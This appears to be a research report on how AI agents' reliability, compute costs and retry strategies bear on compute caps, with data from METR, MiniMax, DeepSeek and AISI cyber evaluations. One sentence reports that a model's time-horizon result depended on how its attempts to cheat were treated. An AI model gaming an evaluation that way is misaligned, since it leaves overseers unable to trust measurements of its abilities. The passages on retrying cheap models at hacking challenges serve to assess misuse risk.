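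In OpenAI's data on its own research work, the agents' success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. According to a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the task length would have reduced the success rate from 46% to about 21%. But the agents succeed in 79% of jobs that involve monitoring a training run and only 25% of jobs that involve writing code to serve models. With work this varied, the overall success rate could fall slowly even if the failure rate were constant within each job.

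### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Running the same task several times helps to separate these explanations. Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If every attempt has the same independent chance p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. Two agents with the same average score can still differ greatly on both measures:

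| Agent | Average score | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 70% chance on every task | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| Always solves 70% of tasks and never the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A hacker who can fail repeatedly without being noticed needs only a high pass@k, but a company that lets an agent pay invoices unsupervised needs a high pass^k. A compressed model could keep its average score while becoming less consistent, and only pass^k would show the loss.

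OpenAI reports a pass^5 score, the share of questions a model answers correctly on all five attempts, for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. The model scored 62.5% on a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average score on a single attempt must be between 62.5% and 91%. The average would be 62.5% if the model always solved some questions and never solved the rest, and 91% if all the questions were equally hard for it.

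METR's data allow similar calculations because, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most models about eight times on each task. If a model succeeds in six of eight runs, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 54%. In an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Agents are therefore more consistent on a given task than their average scores suggest. In another analysis that Zhao cites, the 50% horizon for succeeding four times in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding once. It would have been four times shorter with a constant failure rate and equally hard tasks.

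Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so pass^2 on one-hour tasks should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. This also holds for a mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at both lengths. If pass^2 is higher, the failure rate must be higher in the second hour of a long task than in the first.

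None of Zhao's main estimates from METR's data showed a clearly falling failure rate. The rate appeared to rise for all five leading models in METR's older task suite. In the newer suite, it appeared to rise for nine of ten leading models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

These results weaken the case for a falling rate but don't establish a rising one. The rate could also appear to rise because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent, or because repeated runs tend to fail together for some outside reason. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Zhao calls for experiments that use the same task at several lengths.

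The dispute affects how much horizon an agent loses when developers compress it. Suppose compression doubles the failure rate at every point of a task. The 50% horizon then shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/k):

| How the failure rate changes during a task | Shape k | Reduction in the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (lowest of Hamilton's estimates for leading models) | 0.6 | 3.2x |
| Constant, including a fixed mixture of easy and hard tasks | 1 | 2x |
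| Rises (Zhao's median estimate for the newer suite) | About 1.5 | 1.6x |

If failure rates rise as Zhao's estimates suggest, long tasks magnify the damage from compression somewhat less than the simple step model implies.

### Small and large models on a long, simple task

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably models of different sizes carry out many steps in a row. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so failures come from carrying out the steps rather than from working out what to do.

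The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, asking them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models got the first step right almost every time. But the larger models stayed correct for many more turns, and the benefit of extra size did not appear to shrink. This is strong evidence that a small model can match a large one on a single step and still do much worse on a long job.

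Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% chance of success per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy per turn fell during the run, so a test of the first turn overstated how long the models could continue.

Sinha and colleagues then looked for the cause by editing the record of earlier turns. When they replaced every earlier answer with a correct one, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, and larger models lost less. Accuracy fell further when they inserted wrong answers instead, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes.

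Using a larger model is not enough to prevent self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but they got worse as the researchers added errors.

Self-conditioning, where a mistake left in the record may prompt new ones, matters most in jobs where an agent can repair its mistakes. If the first error ruins the job, later errors make no difference. A compressed model that starts with more errors could go on to make them more and more often. Jang and colleagues saw no sign of this in their 4-bit Gemma agent, which made bad calls at a similar multiple of the original model's rate throughout the conversation.

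The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trains models to complete the task correctly instead of continuing the text, or because the record leaves out the models' earlier reasoning, so they treat each turn afresh. Removing old turns from the record also helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

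Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. In another experiment, the researchers gave each model many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model managed more than six words, and DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four. With reasoning, its counterpart DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

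Larger models kept their advantage when the models reasoned, so shrinking a model still somewhat reduces the number of steps it can complete reliably. But reasoning made a far bigger difference than size in the one-turn test, and developers can train small models to reason too. Reasoning tokens count toward a compute cap, so a small model that reasons saves less compute than its size suggests.

The task is artificial, and doing well on it does not guarantee success in a real job with many possible actions. Sinha and colleagues did find self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

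### METR's latest time horizons

METR changed its task suite in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's headline figure is normally the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so Astra probably fails about half of such tasks.

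It is unclear what this implies for work that needs higher reliability. If Astra's 50% horizon of a working week means 40 hours and its failure rate is constant, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours and its 99% horizon about 35 minutes. If the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons is proportionally as wide as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be less than four hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus complains that a 50% standard does not measure reliability at all, and that results at 95% or 99% are missing.

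The horizons are also imprecise. METR estimates each one by fitting a curve to results from many tasks, with little data for the longest ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the older suite had few very long tasks and that many of the estimates of how long those tasks take humans were guesses. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated the model's attempts to cheat.

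METR's tasks also differ from much real work in ways that affect the step model. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them are "punishing", so a mistake usually doesn't make an agent fail. All the original tasks can also be scored automatically. The November update added tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

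Progress in everyday research may also be slower than on METR's tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that agents' 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. However, OpenAI's data covers only the tasks that employees chose to give to agents, and employees may assign harder ones as the agents improve.

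### Long jobs and the erosion rate

A short horizon can be another constant handicap that leaves the erosion rate unchanged. Suppose halving a model's errors per step takes four times the compute, and each year developers halve the errors at any given amount of compute. After a year, a model needs a quarter as much compute to reach any given error rate, whether one error in 100 steps or one in 10,000.

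Agents would fall behind if more efficient inference methods left some errors that further gains could not remove. With a permanent floor of 0.5% fatal errors per step, a model could not improve on the 138 steps in the first example, however efficient each step became. The floor would be hard to detect in a chat test, since the model could still answer 99.5% of one-step questions correctly. None of the experiments with compressed or small models has shown such a floor.

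Agents could also gain faster than chat. If a change to training or the harness takes little compute and lets a model repair 90% of its errors, its success rate on one-step questions rises from 99% to 99.9%, while its horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. A chat benchmark would show almost no progress. The repair prompt for the 4-bit Gemma agent was a small change of this kind. The reasoning in Sinha and colleagues' experiments was a larger one, though it also used more tokens.

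In OpenAI's figures, improvements appear to reach longer work. Between March and the November report, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, a larger relative gain for the longer tasks. Under the half-life model, the failure rate per unit of task time roughly halved in both groups. The figures do not hold compute per task fixed, so some of the gain may come from running the agents for longer.

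OpenAI also claims large savings on multi-step work. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. Prices per token fell by only 20%, so most of the saving probably came from using fewer tokens. These are OpenAI's own results, and at least some of its scores on the benchmark give partial credit. An agent can earn such credit without finishing the job, so these scores can understate how much reliability falls over many steps.

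## Coherence in long contexts and its computing cost

On a long job, an agent has to act on goals, facts and decisions from much earlier in its work, and looking back at them takes computation. Chat needs little of this computation because its texts are short. Developers have recently cut the amount needed several times over, so agents have gained efficiency that chat has not. Some of the methods that reduce computation make models worse at using text from much earlier. In tests by the Chinese company MiniMax, one such method lowered most agent scores but left scores on the main short tests almost unchanged. Newer designs seem to do better, although most of the evidence comes from their developers.

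### What coherence means

Coherence is the ability to keep track of goals, facts and earlier decisions over a long run. It differs from per-step reliability, which is the chance of getting a step right given what the step requires. For example, a coding agent may write working code at step 90 but save its results in a format it rejected at step 10. That step is wrong only because of the earlier decision.

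Simulations such as Vending-Bench test coherence by having an agent run a vending-machine business over a long period. Ordering stock and setting prices are easy, but the agent also has to track what it has ordered, received and sold. Lapses occur on shorter jobs too. Tambi and colleagues told their agents to reply only once, with a finished answer, but 16 of the 420 attempts in Anthropic's Claude Code harness ended with a note that work was still under way.

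A researcher can separate coherence from reliability by giving a model the same step after a short record of earlier steps and after a long one. Sinha and colleagues came close to this test in their addition experiment. Small models without reasoning lost more accuracy than large ones even when the record had no errors, so small models may lose coherence sooner.

### The cost of attention

To use earlier text through attention, a model computes three lists of numbers for every token in each layer, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the new token's query with the key of every earlier token and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. It then averages the earlier values using those shares. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the standard formula for one attention head, a unit that does this separately from the others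 in its layer:

output = Σ softmax(q · kₛ / √d_h) × vₛ

Here q is the new token's query, kₛ and vₛ are the key and value of token s, and d_h is the length of each list. The sum runs over every token so far. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the software keeps them in the KV cache.

Let d be the attention width, which is the combined length of the queries in all of a layer's heads. Comparing the new token with one earlier token takes d multiplications and about d additions, and so does adding that token's value to the average. That makes 4d operations per earlier token in each layer. With L layers and n tokens of context, the total is

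FLOP per generated token ≈ 2N + 4 × L × d × n

The first term is the cost of using the weights, which is the same at any length. The second grows with the context. Take a model with N = 100 billion active parameters, 60 layers and an attention width of 8,192:

- The weights take 200 billion FLOP per token.
- At 2,000 tokens of context, attention adds about 4 billion, or 2%.
- At 200,000 tokens, it adds about 393 billion, nearly twice the cost of the weights.

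Attention and the active parameters require equal compute per token at a context length of about 102,000 tokens. Cutting the active parameters to a tenth without changing attention would reduce total compute per token 8.5-fold at 2,000 tokens but only 1.4-fold at 200,000. Smaller models usually have fewer layers and narrower attention too, so the difference between short and long contexts is often smaller than this.

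Attention can take an even larger share of the computation in mixture-of-experts models, because they combine few active parameters with wide attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 6 billion active parameters, 41 layers and an attention width of 8,192. With full attention, this model would need as many operations for attention as for its weights at only 9,000 tokens, and 22 times as many at 200,000 tokens.

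In the model tested by Lai and colleagues, 64 query heads share four sets of keys and values, so the KV cache needs one-sixteenth of the memory it would need if each head had its own set. Sharing does not reduce the number of operations, because each query head's comparisons are still computed separately.

### Where agents' tokens go

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. On average, a repair used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question. Most of the difference was input tokens, because the harness sent the model the entire record so far at every step.

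Token use also varied between a model's four attempts at the same repair. The highest total was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times as high. Using more tokens did not reliably lead to success. In the runs that used more tokens, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files, which Bai and colleagues interpret as inefficient searching. Some of this repetition could also be a loss of coherence, if an agent reopens a file because it no longer uses what it read there.

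Nearly all of this input is text that the model has already processed. In the runs by Tambi and colleagues, cached text made up about 93% of input tokens on average, ranging from 75% for Grok 4.7 to 99% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports a similar share, 96.3%, in 2,700 coding runs with Kimi K3.

Dollar costs are less consistent. Cached input was the largest expense in Bai and colleagues' analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in Smékal's runs, output made up 51% of the cost and only 2.7% of the tokens. The split between input and output costs depends on each provider's prices.

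### Prompt caching

Prompt caching avoids reprocessing the record, but each new token still requires computing attention over the stored keys and values.

Suppose an agent works for 50 steps and each step adds 4,000 tokens, for a final context of 200,000. Without caching, the model processes 4,000 tokens at the first step, 8,000 at the second and so on, or 5.1 million in all. With caching, it processes 200,000, and the other 96% of its input comes from the cache. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, the total falls from about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP to 7.9 × 10^16, a 21-fold reduction. In a conversation with five exchanges of 400 tokens each, caching reduces the total only threefold.

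Caching should not make the model less accurate, because it reuses the same intermediate results. But it takes storage and works only while the earlier text stays exactly the same. If the harness changes a line near the beginning, the model has to process everything after that line again.

Agents therefore gained far more from caching than chat did, but they already have most of that gain. In the 50-step example, caching can supply at most 96% of input tokens, and Kimi K3 reached that level in Smékal's runs. Some agents could still improve. In Tambi and colleagues' test, Grok 4.7 processed about 970,000 uncached input tokens per attempt, compared with about 150,000 new tokens for Claude Opus 5.5.

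### Attention that uses less of the text

Three families of methods reduce the second term of the formula.

A **sliding-window attention** layer processes each token using only the most recent text, such as the last few thousand tokens. The computation per token stops growing once the text is longer than the window. The layer cannot directly access older text, so developers usually combine such layers with full-attention layers in a hybrid model.

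**Linear attention** replaces the list of earlier tokens with a table of fixed size, which the model updates at each token. In a version called Lightning Attention, the update is

new table = γ × old table + (new value × new key)

where γ is a number slightly below 1. The cost is the same at any length, but old information fades. If γ is 0.9999, a fact keeps 37% of its original strength after 10,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 100,000. Other heads may use a γ closer to 1, but each table still has to hold more and more text in the same space.

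**Sparse attention** keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, in full or condensed, and selects a few to consult at each step. An old fact stays available, but the model will miss it if the tokens that hold it aren't selected.

The table shows what sparse attention would do for the 100-billion-parameter model if each token consulted 2,048 earlier tokens at most.

| Billions of FLOP per token | At 2,000 tokens | At 200,000 tokens |
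|---|---|---|
| Original model | 204 | 593 |
| A tenth of the active parameters | 24 | 413 |
| Sparse attention | 204 | 204 |
| Both changes | 24 | 24 |

Sparse attention saves no operations on the short text and almost two thirds of them on the long one. These figures exclude the work of selecting the tokens, so the real savings are smaller. Over the whole 50-step run, sparse attention would save only about half the operations because the context is shorter in the early steps.

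### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax built MiniMax-Text-01 as a hybrid of Lightning Attention and full attention. For its successor, M2, the company returned to full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) explained that methods using less compute still needed work before they could clearly outperform full attention.

Haohai Sun, the company's pre-training lead, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. The team built a new test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether the test would predict real performance in still larger models.

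MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2 and reported the results in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The first six rows below compare the models before their final training, and the rest after fine-tuning on examples.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
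| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation into English using material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web research) | 32.8 | 28.7 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 53.4 | 51.5 |
| XBench-ds (search) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
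| τ²-bench retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The hybrid matched full attention on exam questions, mathematics and texts of 32,000 tokens, but did much worse at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of retrieval tests. It also did worse on five of the seven agent tests. These results are the best evidence so far that an efficiency method can hurt agents without lowering scores on short tests.

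The agent results are less clear than the retrieval results. The hybrid's average fell by only 2.1 points across the seven agent tests and rose by 0.4 points across five tests of general knowledge and reasoning. MiniMax gives no margins of error for these scores. It attributes the drop to context length, because the hybrid did worse on tests that needed more than 32,000 tokens and had mixed results on shorter ones. If so, agents would be affected because their records get long, but so would a chatbot that answers questions about a long book.

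Sun attributes the failure partly to when the team introduced the windows. Some attention heads learn early in training to find matching text far back in the context, and by the time the team added the windows, further training could hardly change those heads. Performance then fell as the context grew, which Sun calls "unacceptable in agentic scenarios".

The Chinese company Xiaomi had more success with a sliding-window hybrid. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a learned adjustment that lets an attention head put little or no weight on the tokens in its window when none are relevant. With this adjustment, the hybrid matched or beat full attention in Xiaomi's tests. The loss MiniMax found may therefore come from how it built its hybrids rather than from sliding windows in general.

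*The MiniMax-M2 Series* also lists prompt caching among the features that linear attention does not yet support well. For the 50-step agent, a model without caching would need about 13 times as many operations as one with full attention and caching, even if its attention required no operations at all. Sun expects engineers to solve the caching problem.

### Sparse attention since M2

By June 2026, MiniMax had adopted sparse attention for its next model, M3. The method divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small extra component scores the blocks, and each group of attention heads attends to the 16 highest-scoring ones, or at most 2,048 tokens. The current token's block is always among the 16.

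Lai and colleagues calculate that at a million tokens of context, this cuts the attention operations per token by a factor of 28.4. When the operations that use the model's weights are included, the total for their test model would fall about 23-fold, from 1.36 trillion FLOP per token to 59 billion. At 2,000 tokens of context, the total would not fall. On Nvidia's H800 chips, the model processed a million-token input 14.2 times faster and generated output 7.6 times faster.

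They trained models with full and sparse attention on the same amount of text and found similar scores on most tests. At 128,000 tokens, the overall RULER score was 72.0 with full attention and 72.1 for a model converted to sparse attention. On HELMET, another set of long-text tests, the scores were 46.5 and 45.9. The largest drop they report on either set was 2.1 points, on tasks that involve ranking and using retrieved documents. They acknowledge that a gap in long-text retrieval remains.

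The evidence about agents is thin. Lai and colleagues found almost no difference in how well the models predicted the text of agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench and τ²-bench, but they did not have the models carry out the tasks. A model can predict nearly every token of a recorded run and still miss the few that determine whether the task succeeds. Given the experience with MiniMax-Text-01, similar scores on indirect tests are weak evidence that no capability is missing.

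The computation DeepSeek's models need for long contexts fell sharply within one generation. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens of context, the Pro version needs 27% as many operations per token as the previous model, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. In a short chat, where the weights account for most of the computation, it probably needs somewhat more operations per token than V3.2.

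The smaller Flash version needs 10% as many operations as V3.2 at that length. It matches Pro on several agent tests but falls behind on harder ones. The two versions differ in size as well as computation, so these results do not show that using less computation for attention causes the gap.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* goes further, needing only a quarter more computation to write a token when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. (This counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter, much as a cap that converts to 16-bit equivalents would.) The model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. In Tambi and colleagues' test, it read about 125,000 uncached tokens and wrote 101,000 per attempt, so using fewer parameters for reading saves about 28% of the operations that involve the weights.

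DeepSeek says the new model matches leading closed models on standard agent tests but trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge. The gap on scientific tasks looks more like a loss of breadth in knowledge than a loss of coherence.

### Smaller KV caches

The KV cache can take up more memory than the model itself. If every query head in the 100-billion-parameter example had its own keys and values, stored in 16 bits, a context of 200,000 tokens would fill about 393 gigabytes, compared with 200 gigabytes for the active weights.

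Developers shrink the cache in several ways:

- Heads or layers share keys and values.
- The software stores the cached numbers in fewer bits, much as weight quantization does for the model.
- The software deletes entries that seem unimportant. H2O and SnapKV, two methods that Lai and colleagues describe, judge this by how much attention the entries have received so far.

Deleting entries is probably the riskiest method for agents. An instruction such as "never email the client directly" may be irrelevant for the first 300 steps and then determine whether step 301 is correct. A method that chooses what to delete based on past attention could remove the instruction before then. Storing numbers less precisely keeps every entry but makes each one a little less accurate.

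*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shares keys and values across layers and stores them in a 4-bit cache. The main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as in V4-Flash and 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model. At that rate, a million tokens need less than one gigabyte, compared with 389 gigabytes at the first model's rate. DeepSeek reports only marginal losses from the 4-bit cache in its own tests.

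Like other memory savings, a smaller cache matters mainly when there is a limit on installed chips. Deleting cache entries also saves operations, because the model attends to fewer entries when it processes each later token.

### Summarising old context

A harness can also replace old text with a summary. Suppose the agent with 200,000 tokens of context writes a 10,000-token summary and continues from that alone. Each new token then takes about 220 billion FLOP instead of 593 billion. Writing the summary and reading it back takes about 8 × 10^15 FLOP, and the shorter context saves that much over roughly the next 22,000 tokens.

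Frequent summaries are less worthwhile because each one changes the text, so the agent cannot reuse its cache for the part that the summary replaces. Smékal calculates that shortening the input would affect only a small part of the Kimi K3 runs' cost, and that reducing the number of steps would save more.

Summarising can harm coherence because the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. If the summary records that a database migration failed but not why, the agent may try the same approach again. Keeping the full record in a file lets the agent look up details later, if it realises something is missing.

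Shortening the record can also help, and removing old turns did so in experiments by Sinha and colleagues. Their task made this unusually easy because the latest running total contained everything the model needed from earlier turns. But a software project involves many facts that no single line contains.

### Whether agents gain faster or slower

The cost savings are larger for agents. Caching cut costs 21-fold for the example agent and threefold for the example chat, and sparse attention helps only when the context is long. An erosion rate measured on short questions would miss both effects, so a regulator who relied on it could expect a cap to hold longer against agents than it would.

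Lower accuracy offsets some of this saving. In MiniMax's tests, the sliding-window hybrid completed 50.2% of software repairs instead of 54.7%. If the agent can retry failed repairs, it would need about 9% more attempts per completed repair, and even a modest saving in attention compute would outweigh that. On τ²-bench telecom, the hybrid would need about 55% more attempts. Those conversations are probably too short for sliding-window attention to save that much compute, so the hybrid could use more overall.

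These losses also don't seem to grow from year to year. MiniMax rejected its hybrids in 2025 and adopted a sparse design in 2026 with much smaller reported losses. But no one has shown that the newer designs stay coherent over runs of several days, and the early hybrids also passed the tests used at the time.

The faster efficiency gains for agents will probably not last, because once attention takes almost no compute, little more can be saved on long contexts. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at a million tokens, removing all the extra computation due to the long context would cut the operations per generated token by only a fifth. After that, agents that use such models can reduce their compute only in the ways that chat can, through fewer active parameters or fewer tokens per task.

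## How far extra computing can make up for a weaker model

A cheap model that usually fails can still do harm if the person running it can recognise a success and retry without penalty. The argument for a longer-lasting cap assumes that dangerous agents must be reliable and coherent. This holds for harms where one mistake ruins the attempt or exposes the person behind it, but many other harms allow repeated cheap attempts. Retrying does not help, however, if the model cannot do some part of the task.

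### The cost of one success

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the user can tell when one has worked. A success then takes 1/p attempts on average, so

expected cost of one success = c / p

This is the measure behind *Cost-of-Pass*. It has no finite value when p is zero.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Expected cost of one success |
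|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 50% | 200 |
| Compressed | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Compressed, with more damage | 10 | 2% | 500 |

An attempt with the compressed model costs a tenth as much as one with the large model, so the compressed model is the better choice if it succeeds at least 5% of the time, a tenth of the large model's success rate.

*When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that a leading model solved one hacking challenge in 1.7% of attempts and another in about 4%. Despite these low rates, a success cost only $224 on the first challenge and $965 on the second, including failed attempts, which made up most of the expense. On the second challenge, a successful attempt cost about $7, but the average attempt cost $40 because failed attempts ran until they reached a limit.

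### When failures have consequences

The comparison changes if each failure brings a loss L, such as a burned account or a damaged machine. There are (1 − p)/p failures for every success on average, so the expected cost becomes

c / p + L × (1 − p) / p

The large model is cheaper than the 10% model once L exceeds 12.5, which is only slightly more than the price of one cheap attempt. The table compares the same models under five conditions, including free retries and a loss of 50 per failure.

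| Condition | Large (50%) | Compressed (10%) | Compressed (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries are free: cost of one success | 200 | 100 | 500 |
| Each failure costs another 50: cost of one success | 250 | 550 | 2,950 |
| Only one attempt is possible: chance of success | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the target and ending the effort: chance of success | 83% | 36% | 9% |
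| The user mistakes 5% of failures for successes: share of accepted results that really work | 95% | 69% | 29% |

The last two rows use the same formula, p / (p + x(1 − p)), where x is the 20% chance of exposure or the 5% chance of a mistaken acceptance. More computing doesn't improve either result.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied short programming problems whose incomplete tests sometimes accept wrong programs. Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of retries would let them match a sufficiently strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. When the researchers counted the harm from accepting wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

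Even for long jobs, reliability matters much less when mistakes leave earlier work intact. Suppose a job has ten equal stages, and the user can recognise a finished stage, keep it and repeat only the stage that failed. The large model's 50% chance on the whole job corresponds to about 93% per stage, and the weakest model's 2% corresponds to about 68%. Saving progress reduces the expected computing needed to finish from 200 to about 107 for the large model, and from 500 to about 15 for the weakest one.

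### When retries help a weak model

The formula also assumes that failures are partly due to chance. In METR's data, however, repeated runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail. If a 10% success rate means that a model always defeats one target in ten and never defeats the others, retrying against a particular target is useless. Someone who doesn't care which target they defeat still spends 100 per success.

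Retries can make up for a model's small size if it has the right training, but some weak models gain almost nothing from them. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) gave coding models up to 16 attempts at command-line tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B barely improved with more attempts, while models trained on records of such work gained 20% to 30%. The trained model with 32 billion parameters solved 63% of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts, and it matched or beat the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B at every number of attempts.

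The evidence on short questions is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model many times per question and compared it with one pass of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. With equal compute, the small model was about 13% less accurate. The paper cites earlier work that found the opposite, and notes that quantization may have hurt the small model more than the large one.

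Repeated attempts seem to help less with agent work than with answering questions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten runs that split the same total number of tokens. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it, and averaged the results over six models.

| Test | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
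|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| HLE (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software work) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics with tools, 12 problems) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Each attempt at an agent task needs a large token budget before it makes progress. Splitting a budget across ten runs beat spending it on one long run once the total reached about 219,000 tokens on HLE, but only above 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with a single long run.

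McFadyen and colleagues also tested how much it helps a model to be told whether its answers are correct. On HLE, letting a model submit further answers in the same run added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. A run without feedback still counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, so the gains without feedback overstate what a user who can't recognise the right answer would get.

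### How success rises with spending

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

The best token allowance depends on whether the user can retry. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its whole allowance, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens with short runs and 167 million with long ones. A user who can retry freely would therefore choose short runs, but one with a single attempt would choose a long run for its higher chance of success. In AISI's measurements, the tokens used per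 success first fell as the allowance grew, then rose as more tokens went into runs that had already gone wrong.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain by task length. For current frontier models, raising the token allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models benefited more, so the fitted trend in time horizons among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher allowance. A regulator who tested agents with small allowances would therefore underestimate both their current ability and how fast it is growing.

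AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work, as in coding, cybersecurity and mathematics, and less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual computing allowance.

Even where work is easy to check, very long runs eventually become less efficient than fresh ones:

- *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with allowances of 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All kept improving, but past a certain point a new independent session gained more per token than continuing the old one.
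- In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score on one task from 52.0 to 52.7. Using the same hours for a team of two raised it by 5.4 points.
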